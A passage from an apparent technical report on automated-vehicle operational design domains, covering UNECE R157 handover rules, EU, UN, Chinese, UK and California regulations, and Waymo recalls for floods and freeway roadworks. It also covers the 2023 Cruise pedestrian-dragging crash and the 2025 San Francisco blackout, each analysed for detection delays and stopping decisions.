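R157 also addresses the danger, seen in the driver experiments, that people grab the wheel before they have looked at the road. When a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a request, the system may hand over control only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example because their gaze is mainly on the road ahead. But R157 does not specify how long the driver must have been looking, and the driver can bypass the check by steering firmly, braking while holding the wheel, or pressing the off switch.

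### When ten seconds is too long

The minimum forward detection range that R157 requires is too short for a full handover when a vehicle exits its operational design domain suddenly. The table compares this range with two stopping distances, calculated from R157's figures.

| Speed | Minimum detection range | Immediate stop at 5 m/s² | Ten-second wait, then stop at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 201 m |
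| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49 m | 284 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 524 m |

A car at 130 km/h that first detects a closed lane at 150 metres must start braking within about half a second. R157 therefore requires the system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane without relying on the driver. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake as hard as necessary, even during a takeover request.

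That protection depends on the car's sensors still being able to detect what is ahead. In fog or heavy rain, R157 requires the car to adapt its speed to the range of its sensors. If fog reduces that range to 60 metres, the figures in the table imply a limit of 80 km/h. The rule is sound, but it works only if the monitor detects that the range has shrunk, which is the hard part of detecting fog.

The system may skip the ten-second wait only after a severe failure, such as a loss of power, a brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. Leaving the ODD does not count as one. A car with no such failure that enters very heavy rain at 130 km/h must therefore keep driving while it waits for the driver, and it covers 361 metres in ten seconds if it doesn't slow down. Waiting makes sense if the car can still drive adequately at a lower speed. If the rain prevents it from sensing its surroundings,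 ten more seconds of automated driving could be worse than an immediate stop.

The 4 m/s² braking limit also doesn't apply after a severe failure, or to a very brief jolt meant to get the driver's attention. The limit only partly protects people behind the car, because it is slightly higher than the 3.41 m/s² that caused many rear-end collisions in the Braunschweig simulation of urban traffic. Manufacturers should therefore make the car brake more gently when it has room. The car must stop in the place that reduces risk the most under the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder if the car can change lanes.

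### What an approval shows

A technical service, an organisation that tests vehicles for the approval authority, checks these functions by auditing the manufacturer's safety approach, testing the car on a track and testing it on public roads. Some checks are direct measurements. For example, the manufacturer declares how far ahead the car can detect a road user, and the technical service verifies on the track that the car can detect one at least that far away. For poor visibility, the manufacturer describes how the car detects the problem and compensates for it, and the auditors assess the description.

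A pass therefore shows that the car responded correctly in the staged cases and that the auditors were satisfied with the manufacturer's account of the other cases. It is little evidence of how often the car will miss an exit. If a technical service staged ten exits and the car handled all ten, the service could be 95% confident only that the car misses fewer than about 26% of such exits.

Neither R157's technical requirements nor California's deployment rules set a maximum detection delay or false-alarm rate for ODD exits. R157 does set time limits for monitoring the driver. The system must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than one second. It must also give a warning if it detects too few signs over 30 seconds that the driver is available, and issue a takeover request if that warning lasts 15 seconds.

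R157 even has a formula for cars that cut in. The system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. The first term is the time needed when braking at 6 m/s², and the second leaves 0.35 seconds for the system to respond. At a difference of 36 km/h, the total is about 1.2 seconds. Regulators could write this rule because a cut-in has a definite start, when the other car's tyre is 30 centimetres past the lane marking. Thickening fog has no such moment unless the ODD defines one.

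R157 requires a recorder that logs each takeover request, whether its cause was planned or unplanned, and the time to within one second. The recorder does not have to log when conditions changed, so an investigator cannot use the required data to calculate how long the monitor took to detect the change or to tell whether the request was a false alarm. Storing the visibility and rain readings from the minute before each request would help, but these readings would come from the same sensors that may have been wrong.

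### Vehicles with nobody to take over

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. The ADS must recognise the conditions and boundaries of its ODD and anticipate exits. When it reaches a boundary, it must perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre and alert the operator, if there is one.

The UN's vehicle-regulations forum adopted rules for automated driving in general on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules have two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because countries certify vehicles under different legal systems. Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, the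 regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes two classes of system, one that needs a fallback user and one that does not. A system that needs a fallback user must verify that the user is ready before it hands over control. If a fallback user is missing or does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". This new term is more accurate than "minimal-risk condition", because a vehicle that stops in a motorway lane reduces its risk but does not minimise it.

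The new rules keep one of R157's numbers, a deceleration of 4 m/s². An amendment in May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), put it in an annex table that also covers the fallback. The new rules rely mostly on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale, and less on strict pass/fail tests, as the UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* explain.

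Monitoring after sale works only if manufacturers have to report the right events. In April 2026, SAE International pointed out a gap in the draft, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The draft required manufacturers to report a failure to reach the mitigated risk condition, but not a successful stop in an unsafe place, and it did not define an unsafe place.

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, will apply to new models from July 2027 and to all models a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it requires the ADS in a Level 3 system to perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the fallback user does not take over, and to be capable of changing lanes to do so. R157 requires this lane-changing capability only above 60 km/h.

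Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets general duties and leaves the details to later regulations. A car with a "user-in-charge" must give that person enough time to take over, drive safely and legally in the meantime, and cope safely if they do not respond. When the time runs out, the user loses their immunity from driving offences. A journey without such a user needs a licensed operator.

### Areas that officials can close

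Since 1 July 2026, police officers, firefighters, dispatchers and other emergency officials in California have been able to send manufacturers of driverless vehicles an "emergency geofencing message" to direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area. This creates a kind of exit from the operational design domain that no sensor can detect. The time limits are in the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, and in *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, issued by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

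| What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|
| An official calls the manufacturer's emergency line | Remote staff answer within 30 seconds |
| An official uses the vehicle's voice link | Remote staff respond within 30 seconds |
| An official sends a geofencing message | The manufacturer directs its fleet within 2 minutes |
| A vehicle inside the area leaves it | None |

A vehicle at 50 km/h covers 1.7 kilometres in two minutes, so one a few streets away may enter the area before its manufacturer has to send any instruction.

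The last row has no limit because the rules changed. A California DMV draft (2025) prohibited automated vehicles from operating in the area until the agency that closed it allowed them back. Commenters objected that this went further than the statute, and the DMV agreed, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The adopted definition, in the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, requires the manufacturer to issue the direction. The DMV's public announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), is stronger, stating that vehicles already inside "must exit" and that violations may lead to permit restrictions.

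If a vehicle gets stuck, a manufacturer that sends the instruction after 90 seconds has met the two-minute limit, even if the vehicle is still blocking a fire engine ten minutes later.

In the formal notation, the closure adds one more condition to the ODD:

Spec = (all existing conditions) ∧ (position not in a closed area)

Strictly, an ODD describes what a vehicle's designers built it to do, and a fire doesn't change that. But for a runtime monitor, the closure works like any other boundary, except that an official can draw it around a vehicle that is already driving, even if the road, weather and vehicle are the same as a minute earlier.

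Detection now depends on messages passing from the official to the manufacturer and then to the vehicle. If a connection is lost, the vehicle can fail to detect that it has left its operational design domain, however good its sensors are. A vague location can have the same effect. The official may identify the area by a street address or a junction, and someone must then decide how many surrounding streets the closure covers.

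The usual response to an ODD exit, a minimal-risk manoeuvre, is also wrong here because it stops the vehicle inside the area that officials want to clear. The vehicle should drive out if it can, so it must keep working after leaving its ODD. If it cannot drive out, remote staff must be able to immobilise it, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it.

The DMV can also shrink an ODD for longer. Instead of suspending a permit, it can restrict the area, road types, weather or hours in which a fleet may drive, immediately if there is an imminent hazard. The manufacturer still proposes the ODD but no longer decides its boundary alone.

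### Fixed limits or the manufacturer's own argument

California DMV requires a manufacturer to certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of automated driving outside their ODD. The manufacturer must also describe how the vehicles react if they are outside it anyway, and how they identify weather bad enough to require a stop. They may react by handing control to a person, stopping automatically, or driving on to a safer place. For ordinary exits, the DMV sets no numerical requirements like R157's ten seconds.

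The manufacturer supports its application with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the ADS does not pose an unreasonable risk. The California DMV defends this approach in its statement of reasons, arguing that no single safety standard exists for automated driving. A ten-second wait for a driver to take over suits a private car on a motorway but makes no sense for an empty robotaxi. A safety case can also cover hazards that nobody foresaw when regulators wrote the rules.

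This approach is hard for outsiders to check. California asks for a description of the evidence rather than all of it, because the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". Two manufacturers could make equally persuasive arguments for their monitors even if one took two seconds to detect fog and the other took twenty to detect the same fog. If the rules set a fixed limit on detection time, anyone with a stopwatch and a reliable visibility sensor could check whether each monitor met it.

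But a fixed limit on detection delay alone would do harm, because a manufacturer could meet it by lowering the alarm threshold, which would cause many more false alarms. A limit on false alarms alone would favor monitors that hardly ever raise an alarm. Regulators would have to set both limits, and the right pair would depend on the vehicle's speed, the condition being monitored and what the vehicle does next.

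California's testing requirement could supply some of the evidence. Most manufacturers must drive at least 50,000 miles in the intended ODD before they apply to deploy. If trips average five miles and there is one exit per 200 trips, that gives about 50 exits, close to the 59 needed to check a 95% detection rate. But the data that manufacturers must submit cover mileage, collisions, hard braking, and either system failures or immobilised vehicles, not the number of exits or the delay in detecting them. The DMV has also dropped its older reports of every time a test vehicle left automated mode. It had reason to, because those reports mixed routine interventions with dangerous ones, but they could have shown how often drivers took over at a boundary.

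R157's rule on sensor range is a better model because it combines a fixed minimum with a figure that the manufacturer declares and a technical service verifies. Regulators could treat exit detection the same way. A manufacturer might declare that its car detects visibility below 150 metres within five seconds in 95% of cases, with no more than one false alarm per 100 hours. A technical service could check the first claim with 59 staged exits in a fog chamber, and the second with 300 hours of ordinary driving.

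## Recall reports: robotaxis that drove on into floods and roadworks

Neither the UN's nor California's rules yet require such figures, so outsiders learn how vehicles behave at a boundary mostly from cases that went wrong. In the United States, some of those cases become public through safety recall reports.

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. The manufacturer writes the report itself, on a standard form with fields for the defect, its cause, the sequence of events and the remedy. NHTSA publishes the report and replies with a letter that restates the defect in the agency's own words. The term "recall" is slightly misleading for robotaxis, because the company that built the driving system often owns the fleet and can carry out a recall by sending its vehicles new software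 or by changing where and when they may drive.

In 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported defects that had let its vehicles drive into floodwater and closed freeway lanes. It left the cause field blank in its flood report and its June roadworks report. Neither report includes sensor recordings or a count of the vehicles that handled the same conditions well. The reports can help identify which step failed, but not how often it fails.

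### A vehicle that detected the flood and kept going

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, Texas. The Washington Times (2026) reported no injuries. Waymo concluded that all 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems had the same defect.

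Waymo defines the defect as a vehicle on a faster road that "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane. By this description, the vehicle detected the water but responded wrongly, so a better flood sensor might have changed nothing. NHTSA's letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), does not mention that the water was detected. It describes software that may let a vehicle slow and then enter standing water, which a reader could easily take for a failure to notice the water.

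Waymo reported that the vehicle detected *potentially* impassable water, so the vehicle presumably had some estimate of how likely the water was to be too deep. If the estimate was high and the vehicle drove on anyway, only its response failed. If the estimate was low because the vehicle misjudged the depth, its perception was partly to blame. Without a stated cause, an outsider can't tell which happened.

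Waymo also does not explain why the defect affects only faster roads. One possible reason follows from the cost rule for alarms. If entering a flood is 50 times as bad as a needless stop on a quiet street, the vehicle should stop there once the probability of impassable water passes about 2%. A needless stop is more dangerous on a fast road because of the traffic behind. If it is ten times as bad there as on the quiet street, entering a flood is only five times as bad as stopping needlessly, and the threshold rises to about 17%. A vehicle that puts the probability at 10% would then stop on the quiet street but keep driving on the fast road.

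Slowing down was a sensible first step. A car braking at 4 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop from 40 mph but only 10 metres from 20 mph, so a slower car can get closer, collect more evidence and still stop in time. But slowing down doesn't replace stopping, because deep moving water can carry away a slow car too.

### Keeping vehicles away from the water

On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed what it calls the approved scope of operation. This interim remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep vehicles away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. In its letter of 11 May, NHTSA required Waymo to amend the report to describe the final remedy, which was still in development.

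The interim remedy aimed to keep vehicles away from floods so that they would not have to decide how to respond to one, but this required knowing in advance where the floods would be. CarScoops reported that Waymo used National Weather Service alerts to prepare its vehicles for bad weather. On 20 May, so much rain fell so quickly in Atlanta that another empty Waymo vehicle got stuck in floodwater before the service had issued any alert. The car stayed there for about an hour, until the water went down and a person could drive it away. EVwire places this flood at an intersection. The interim restrictions covered only faster roads, so they might not have kept the car away even if the alert had come in time.

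The next day, Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been without service since April, and Nashville became the sixth city to lose it, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. Suspending service across a whole city is a crude control, but it doesn't require predicting which streets will flood.

Waymo's vehicles may also have made the opposite error. Traffic Technology Today describes a video from early May in which a Waymo car stalled at water on a road in Austin while human drivers in the next lane passed through without difficulty. If the water in the car's lane was as shallow as in the next lane, this was a false alarm. A lower threshold for stopping would cause more stops like this one. Such stops cause problems too, as happened on a much larger scale during the San Francisco blackout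 of December 2025.

Waymo resumed carrying passengers in San Antonio in September (Karlis, 2026, *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers*). *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (CultureMap San Antonio, 2026) reports that by then the company had made its weather alerts respond faster to heavy rain and improved the software that detects floodwater and adjusts the vehicle's route. These changes may be the final remedy that NHTSA had asked for, although CultureMap San Antonio does not identify them as such. The route adjustment comes closest to correcting the original defect, because faster alerts and better detection would not help a vehicle that detects the water and drives on anyway.

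According to the recall report, Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 24 April, almost four weeks before the Atlanta flood, and the remedy restricted the vehicles' driving but did not take the fleet off the road. CultureMap San Antonio also writes, contrary to the report, that Waymo pulled all 3,791 vehicles after the flood.

### Thirteen entries into freeway roadworks

The second recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of events.

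The first group of events was in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo's vehicles did not recognise signs that a ramp was closed, drove past them and entered roadworks. This detection failure was avoidable because the roadworks were planned, and a vehicle given the schedule would not have depended on recognising a sign. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures".

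Those changes did not prevent the second group. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes where construction was under way. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, quotes a passenger who posted the following day that the car "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops".

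According to Waymo, the Bay Area events happened because the system failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo does not specify in the report which reason applies to each of the seven vehicles, and both may apply to some.

The difference matters for the remedy. Suppose a planner scores each possible path by adding up penalties, with 10 points for passing too close to a braking lorry and 5 for crossing a line of cones. If the only way to avoid the lorry is through the cones, the planner will go through the cones. It will do so even if it is certain that they are there, so a better cone detector would not help. Engineers would have to raise the penalty for entering the closure or give the planner another option, such as braking earlier. (The scores are invented, and Waymo has not said which hazards its vehicles were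 avoiding.)

The amended report of 2 July lists changes for both kinds of failure, and others for a vehicle that has already entered the roadworks.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| The vehicle does not recognise the closure | Better recognition of construction zones, and better identification of planned ones before vehicles reach them |
| The vehicle gives the closure too little weight | Higher priority for construction zones over other freeway hazards |
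| The vehicle is already inside | Lower speed when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, better response to emergency vehicles, and more scope for remote assistance |

The changes in the last row are valuable because they help a vehicle that has missed a closure at the entrance. It can still detect the closure from the cones, workers and machines around it, and it can slow down before it is sure. As with water, slowing down on weak evidence does less harm than stopping in a freeway lane. Slowing down also offers real protection in roadworks, though not in a flood, because people on foot have more time to get out of the way and are more likely to survive a slower impact.

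Waymo had stopped all its U.S. freeway rides in May, which ran in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026). The company installed the new software between 16 and 29 June. Waymo says it began returning to freeways on 25 June, but *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (KPRC AM 950, 2026) reported the return in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles only on 30 July. The first vehicles back may have driven without passengers, which could explain the gap.

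### Eleven more in the autumn

Waymo's vehicles continued to enter closed freeway lanes after the remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the recall documents, reports eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, followed by three on 9 November. The three on 9 November were on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

A day later, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo vehicle tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break, in which police cars hold back all the traffic behind them. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. A traffic break is harder to recognise than ordinary roadworks because it is unscheduled, it moves, and the only sign of it may be how the police cars are driving.

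The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A DMV spokesperson called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then withdrew from freeways in its other markets. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

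On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall, numbered 26E086, for closed freeway lanes. It covers 4,488 vehicles, according to both Rivers's account of the documents and Hale (2026), *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, which is the figure from the June recall and probably a mix-up. Unlike the June recall, the new one includes vehicles with the sixth-generation system. At the end of November Waymo had no final remedy, so its vehicles were staying off freeways.

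Waymo filed another recall on the same day, for vehicles that did not respond properly to people directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a vehicle had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). An instruction to stop still applies when the person who gave it is hidden, and a closure continues between cones, so a monitor that uses only what is in view can cancel its alarm too early.

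Waymo's school bus recall may be another case of a remedy that did not work. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes vehicles that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then set off again before the lights went out. Like the vehicle in San Antonio, they began the right response but did not complete it. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after the date Waymo said the remedy was in place. NHTSA is now investigating whether the update failed. A recall report can show that a manufacturer has installed a remedy, but evidence that it works has to come from later driving.

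### Waymo's account and the regulator's

Waymo attributes the closed-lane events to "unusual circumstances" and notes that they caused no collisions or injuries. In June it called its performance around freeway construction zones "an area of improvement" (Quartz, 2026) and stressed that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily. It also says its vehicles have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

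The DMV emphasises that the incursions kept happening after earlier restrictions and corrections, in places where people were working on the road.

These accounts are compatible, but the DMV's is more relevant. Waymo's crash figure covers all its driving, and a fleet could have an excellent overall record while being dangerous in the small part of its driving that passes roadworks. The absence of collisions in the 11 entries is also weak evidence of safety, because the true chance of a collision could still be as high as 24% per entry, at 95% confidence. The evidence is weaker still because that calculation treats the entries as independent, which the three at Burlingame probably were not.

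Waymo's claim that it acted on its own initiative is better supported. It restricted its vehicles on the day of the San Antonio flood, before any regulator required it to, and it stopped its freeway rides in May without an order. In November, however, California acted before Waymo did.

### Why the entries do not give a detection rate

The two roadworks recalls describe 24 entries in all.

| Date (2026) | Place | Entries |
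|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 |
| 1 October to 6 November | Not given | 8 |
| 9 November | Burlingame | 3 |

The reports give neither the number of closures the vehicles detected nor the number they encountered, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate. If Waymo's vehicles encountered 1,100 freeway closures in the autumn and entered 11, they avoided 99% of them; if they encountered 110,000, they avoided 99.99%. Even an exact percentage wouldn't measure detection alone, since some vehicles may have detected a closure and entered it anyway.

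The same gap makes it impossible to judge the June remedy by comparing totals. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If the fleet drove five times as far on freeways in the autumn period, the rate per mile fell by more than 80%, but if it drove half as far, the rate rose.

The entries were also clustered, with 15 of the 24 happening on three days. Vehicles with identical software that reach the same badly marked closure will tend to make the same mistake, so seven entries in one night may represent only one or two independent failures. For the same reason, testing 59 vehicles at a single closure would provide little evidence of how well they detect other closures.

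Recall reports are an even poorer source for false alarms. A manufacturer is unlikely to file a recall because a vehicle brakes for cones stacked beside an open lane, unless such errors cause danger. Judging monitors by recalls alone would therefore favor those that stop the vehicle when it could safely continue.

For planned closures, researchers could calculate how often vehicles that approach a closure drive into it. Matching road authorities' records of when and where they closed lanes with Waymo's records of where its vehicles were would show how many vehicles approached each closure and how many entered it. The vehicles' logs could then show when each one first detected the closure, which would distinguish late detection from a bad decision. The rate for floods is harder to calculate because there is usually no independent record of how deep the water was on a given street at a given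 minute.

### Were these vehicles outside their ODD?

Waymo did not state in either report what the ODD was at the time, so we cannot tell from the reports whether the vehicles left it. In the remedy for the flood case, Waymo changed its scope to exclude "additional operating conditions", which suggests that it had not excluded them before. On that reading, the vehicle in San Antonio was in permitted weather on a permitted road, and it made a driving error inside its ODD. But the ODD may already have excluded impassable water, and the change may only have added a margin around it. In that case, the vehicle left its ODD at the edge of the flood and had detected that it might be doing so.

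The Atlanta vehicle is more likely to have left its ODD undetected. It drove a month after Waymo had narrowed the scope, and Waymo said the rain had come faster than the alerts. If the restrictions covered the flooded road, the vehicle left its ODD without detecting it.

Roadworks are harder to classify. Under J3016, a Level 4 vehicle can meet roadworks within its ODD, and a closed lane is off limits to human drivers too. The 24 entries can therefore be described as ordinary traffic violations unrelated to the limits of Waymo's design, but they can equally be described as ODD exits if the ODD was limited to lanes open to traffic. The vehicle should stay out either way. The label affects which monitor is responsible, because a check of written conditions can raise an alarm only if someone has written the condition down.

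Waymo and the DMV have since moved the boundary. A driverless robotaxi that enters a closed lane on a Californian freeway today is already outside its permitted domain, because it left that domain when it joined the freeway. All 24 of the old events would count as ODD exits under the new boundary, but perhaps none would under the old one. A fair count has to use the version in force on the day of each event. The California DMV's deployment rules include an application form for amending a permit's operational parameters, so the state should be able to establish what it had approved and when, but the federal recall form has no field for the ODD.

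Redrawing a boundary after an accident is often the best quick response. Each of these changes replaced a condition that the vehicle found hard to judge with one that is easier to check. To avoid deep water, the vehicle has to estimate depth from the look of a wet surface, whereas the operator can keep it out of a city under a storm warning just by reading the warning. Avoiding freeways is easier still, because their locations are fixed and mapped. The drawback is that the new boundary also rules out some safe driving. San Antonio went without Waymo's service for more than four months, mostly in weather that the vehicles could have handled.

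The simpler boundary also protects only against the hazards it was designed to avoid. City streets flood and close for roadworks too, and a vehicle no longer allowed on the freeway will drive more on city streets.

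## Incident investigations: when stopping caused harm or blocked the road

In the flood and roadworks recalls, vehicles drove on when they should have stopped. In two San Francisco incidents, problems arose after vehicles had stopped. A Cruise robotaxi moved off again with a person underneath it in October 2023, and hundreds of Waymo vehicles waited in the road during a blackout in December 2025. Investigations and hearings describe these incidents in far more detail than a recall report, though most of the data still come from the companies.

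### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to reconstruct the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told regulators. Cruise attached both reports to its *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024).

At about 9:29 pm, a Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side when a traffic light turned green. On the far side of the junction, a pedestrian was crossing against the signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h (21.7 mph) without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

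| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 m ahead | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right | 31 km/h |
| 0 s | Its front bumper hits her | 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a first stop | 0 |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over | Up to 12 km/h |
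| 5.8 s | A fault monitor triggers an immediate stop | Not given |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 m (20 feet) | 0 |

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian. It would have had to start braking the moment she landed, and a human driver would probably have hit her too. But an alert driver would have noticed the impact and not have driven on before finding out what had happened.

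The car drove on because its software misclassified the collision. The software chose its response to a collision based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would pull over out of traffic in many cases and stay where it was in others. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used to locate objects could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The system wrongly placed her beside the car, classified the collision as a side impact, and chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

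The second error was in the car's map, which mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, where the pull-over was meant to take it, but because of the mislabelling the software rejected its position and the car moved off to find another place to stop. If only one of the errors had occurred, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

The car stopped dragging the pedestrian almost by luck. Her body resisted the car's motion, so the left rear wheel turned differently from the others, and the software stopped the car because it mistook the growing difference for a vehicle fault. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The system briefly detected them but never identified them as part of a person or tracked them.

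### A fixed rule and an uncertain classification

A collision triggered this manoeuvre, not an ODD exit. The car was on an ordinary city street with a green light, and Exponent found no earlier hardware or software fault that could have contributed, so even a perfect ODD monitor would have raised no alarm. The case is still relevant because Cruise had designed the pull-over to bring a car to a minimal-risk condition away from moving traffic, and a vehicle that leaves its ODD may have to do the same.

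Pulling over is often right. If another car scrapes the side of a robotaxi, moving to the edge of the road reduces the danger of a second crash. But the rule acted on the most likely type of collision and ignored the chance that it was wrong. Suppose that driving off with somebody under the car is 100 times as bad as standing needlessly in the lane. To minimize expected harm, the car should then stay put if the probability that somebody is there exceeds about 1%. The probability was surely higher than that after an impact with an object that the sensors had failed to track properly.

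The car's first stop also lasted less than a tenth of a second, which left no time to gather more information. Cruise's remote staff could not have prevented the second movement, which was over in seven seconds. According to notes from an internal interview, one of them could "see and hear the bumps", but Quinn Emanuel could not interview that person to verify the account. If the rule had required a person's approval before the car moved again, the remote staff would have had a chance to keep it still.

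Cruise recalled 950 units of the software and reported that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary. From past driving data and simulations, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 vehicles drove 40,000 miles a year (an invented figure), the fleet would have between one such collision every two or three years and almost four a year. Road testing is unlikely to produce an event that rare. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation, mentions only five collisions with pedestrians among the 2,759 reports it examined. By then Cruise had gone out of business and its software was no longer on public roads, so ordinary driving will not show whether the update worked.

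### Which part of the crash became public first

Early news stories blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. Cruise tried to correct them, but the video it showed journalists ended just before its car hit the pedestrian. By the next morning, more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging. In meetings with officials that day, Cruise played or tried to play the full video, but staff did not point out that the car had moved a second time, and poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three meetings. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

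Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone. It reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but did not interview the regulators. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that the firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Exponent also relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its report has long redactions. The times and speeds in the table are still fairly reliable because the car's cameras and sensors recorded them, but Cruise's intent is harder to establish.

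### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

Asking a person before moving would have helped the pedestrian in the Cruise crash, but it works only if someone is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's first detailed account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, explains that its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a vehicle requested confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing and waited at the junction for the reply.

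Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services. The vehicles had no notable difficulty in the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and sent vehicles to park or return to their depots. Smart Cities Dive reports that the outage peaked at around 3 pm, and Waymo does not explain why the surge in requests came about two hours later. Nightfall may have contributed, since the sun sets at about 5 pm in San Francisco in December.

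Official counts took some time to appear. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo declined to give the number of stalled vehicles at a CPUC conference on 9 January, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the number three weeks later. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, replied with figures from emergency and transit records in its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The county transportation authority, SFCTA, summarised a public hearing on 2 March.

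| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo vehicles in the area at some time from noon to 11 pm | 829 | Waymo |
| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593 | Waymo |
| Vehicles that people had to retrieve | At least 63 | SFCTA |
| Incidents in city records, 2 pm to midnight | 42, against 6 a week earlier | SFMTA |
| Emergency dispatchers' calls to Waymo's hotline | 31, lasting 2 h 36 min in all | SFMTA |
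| Longest of these calls | 53 min, mostly on hold | SFMTA |
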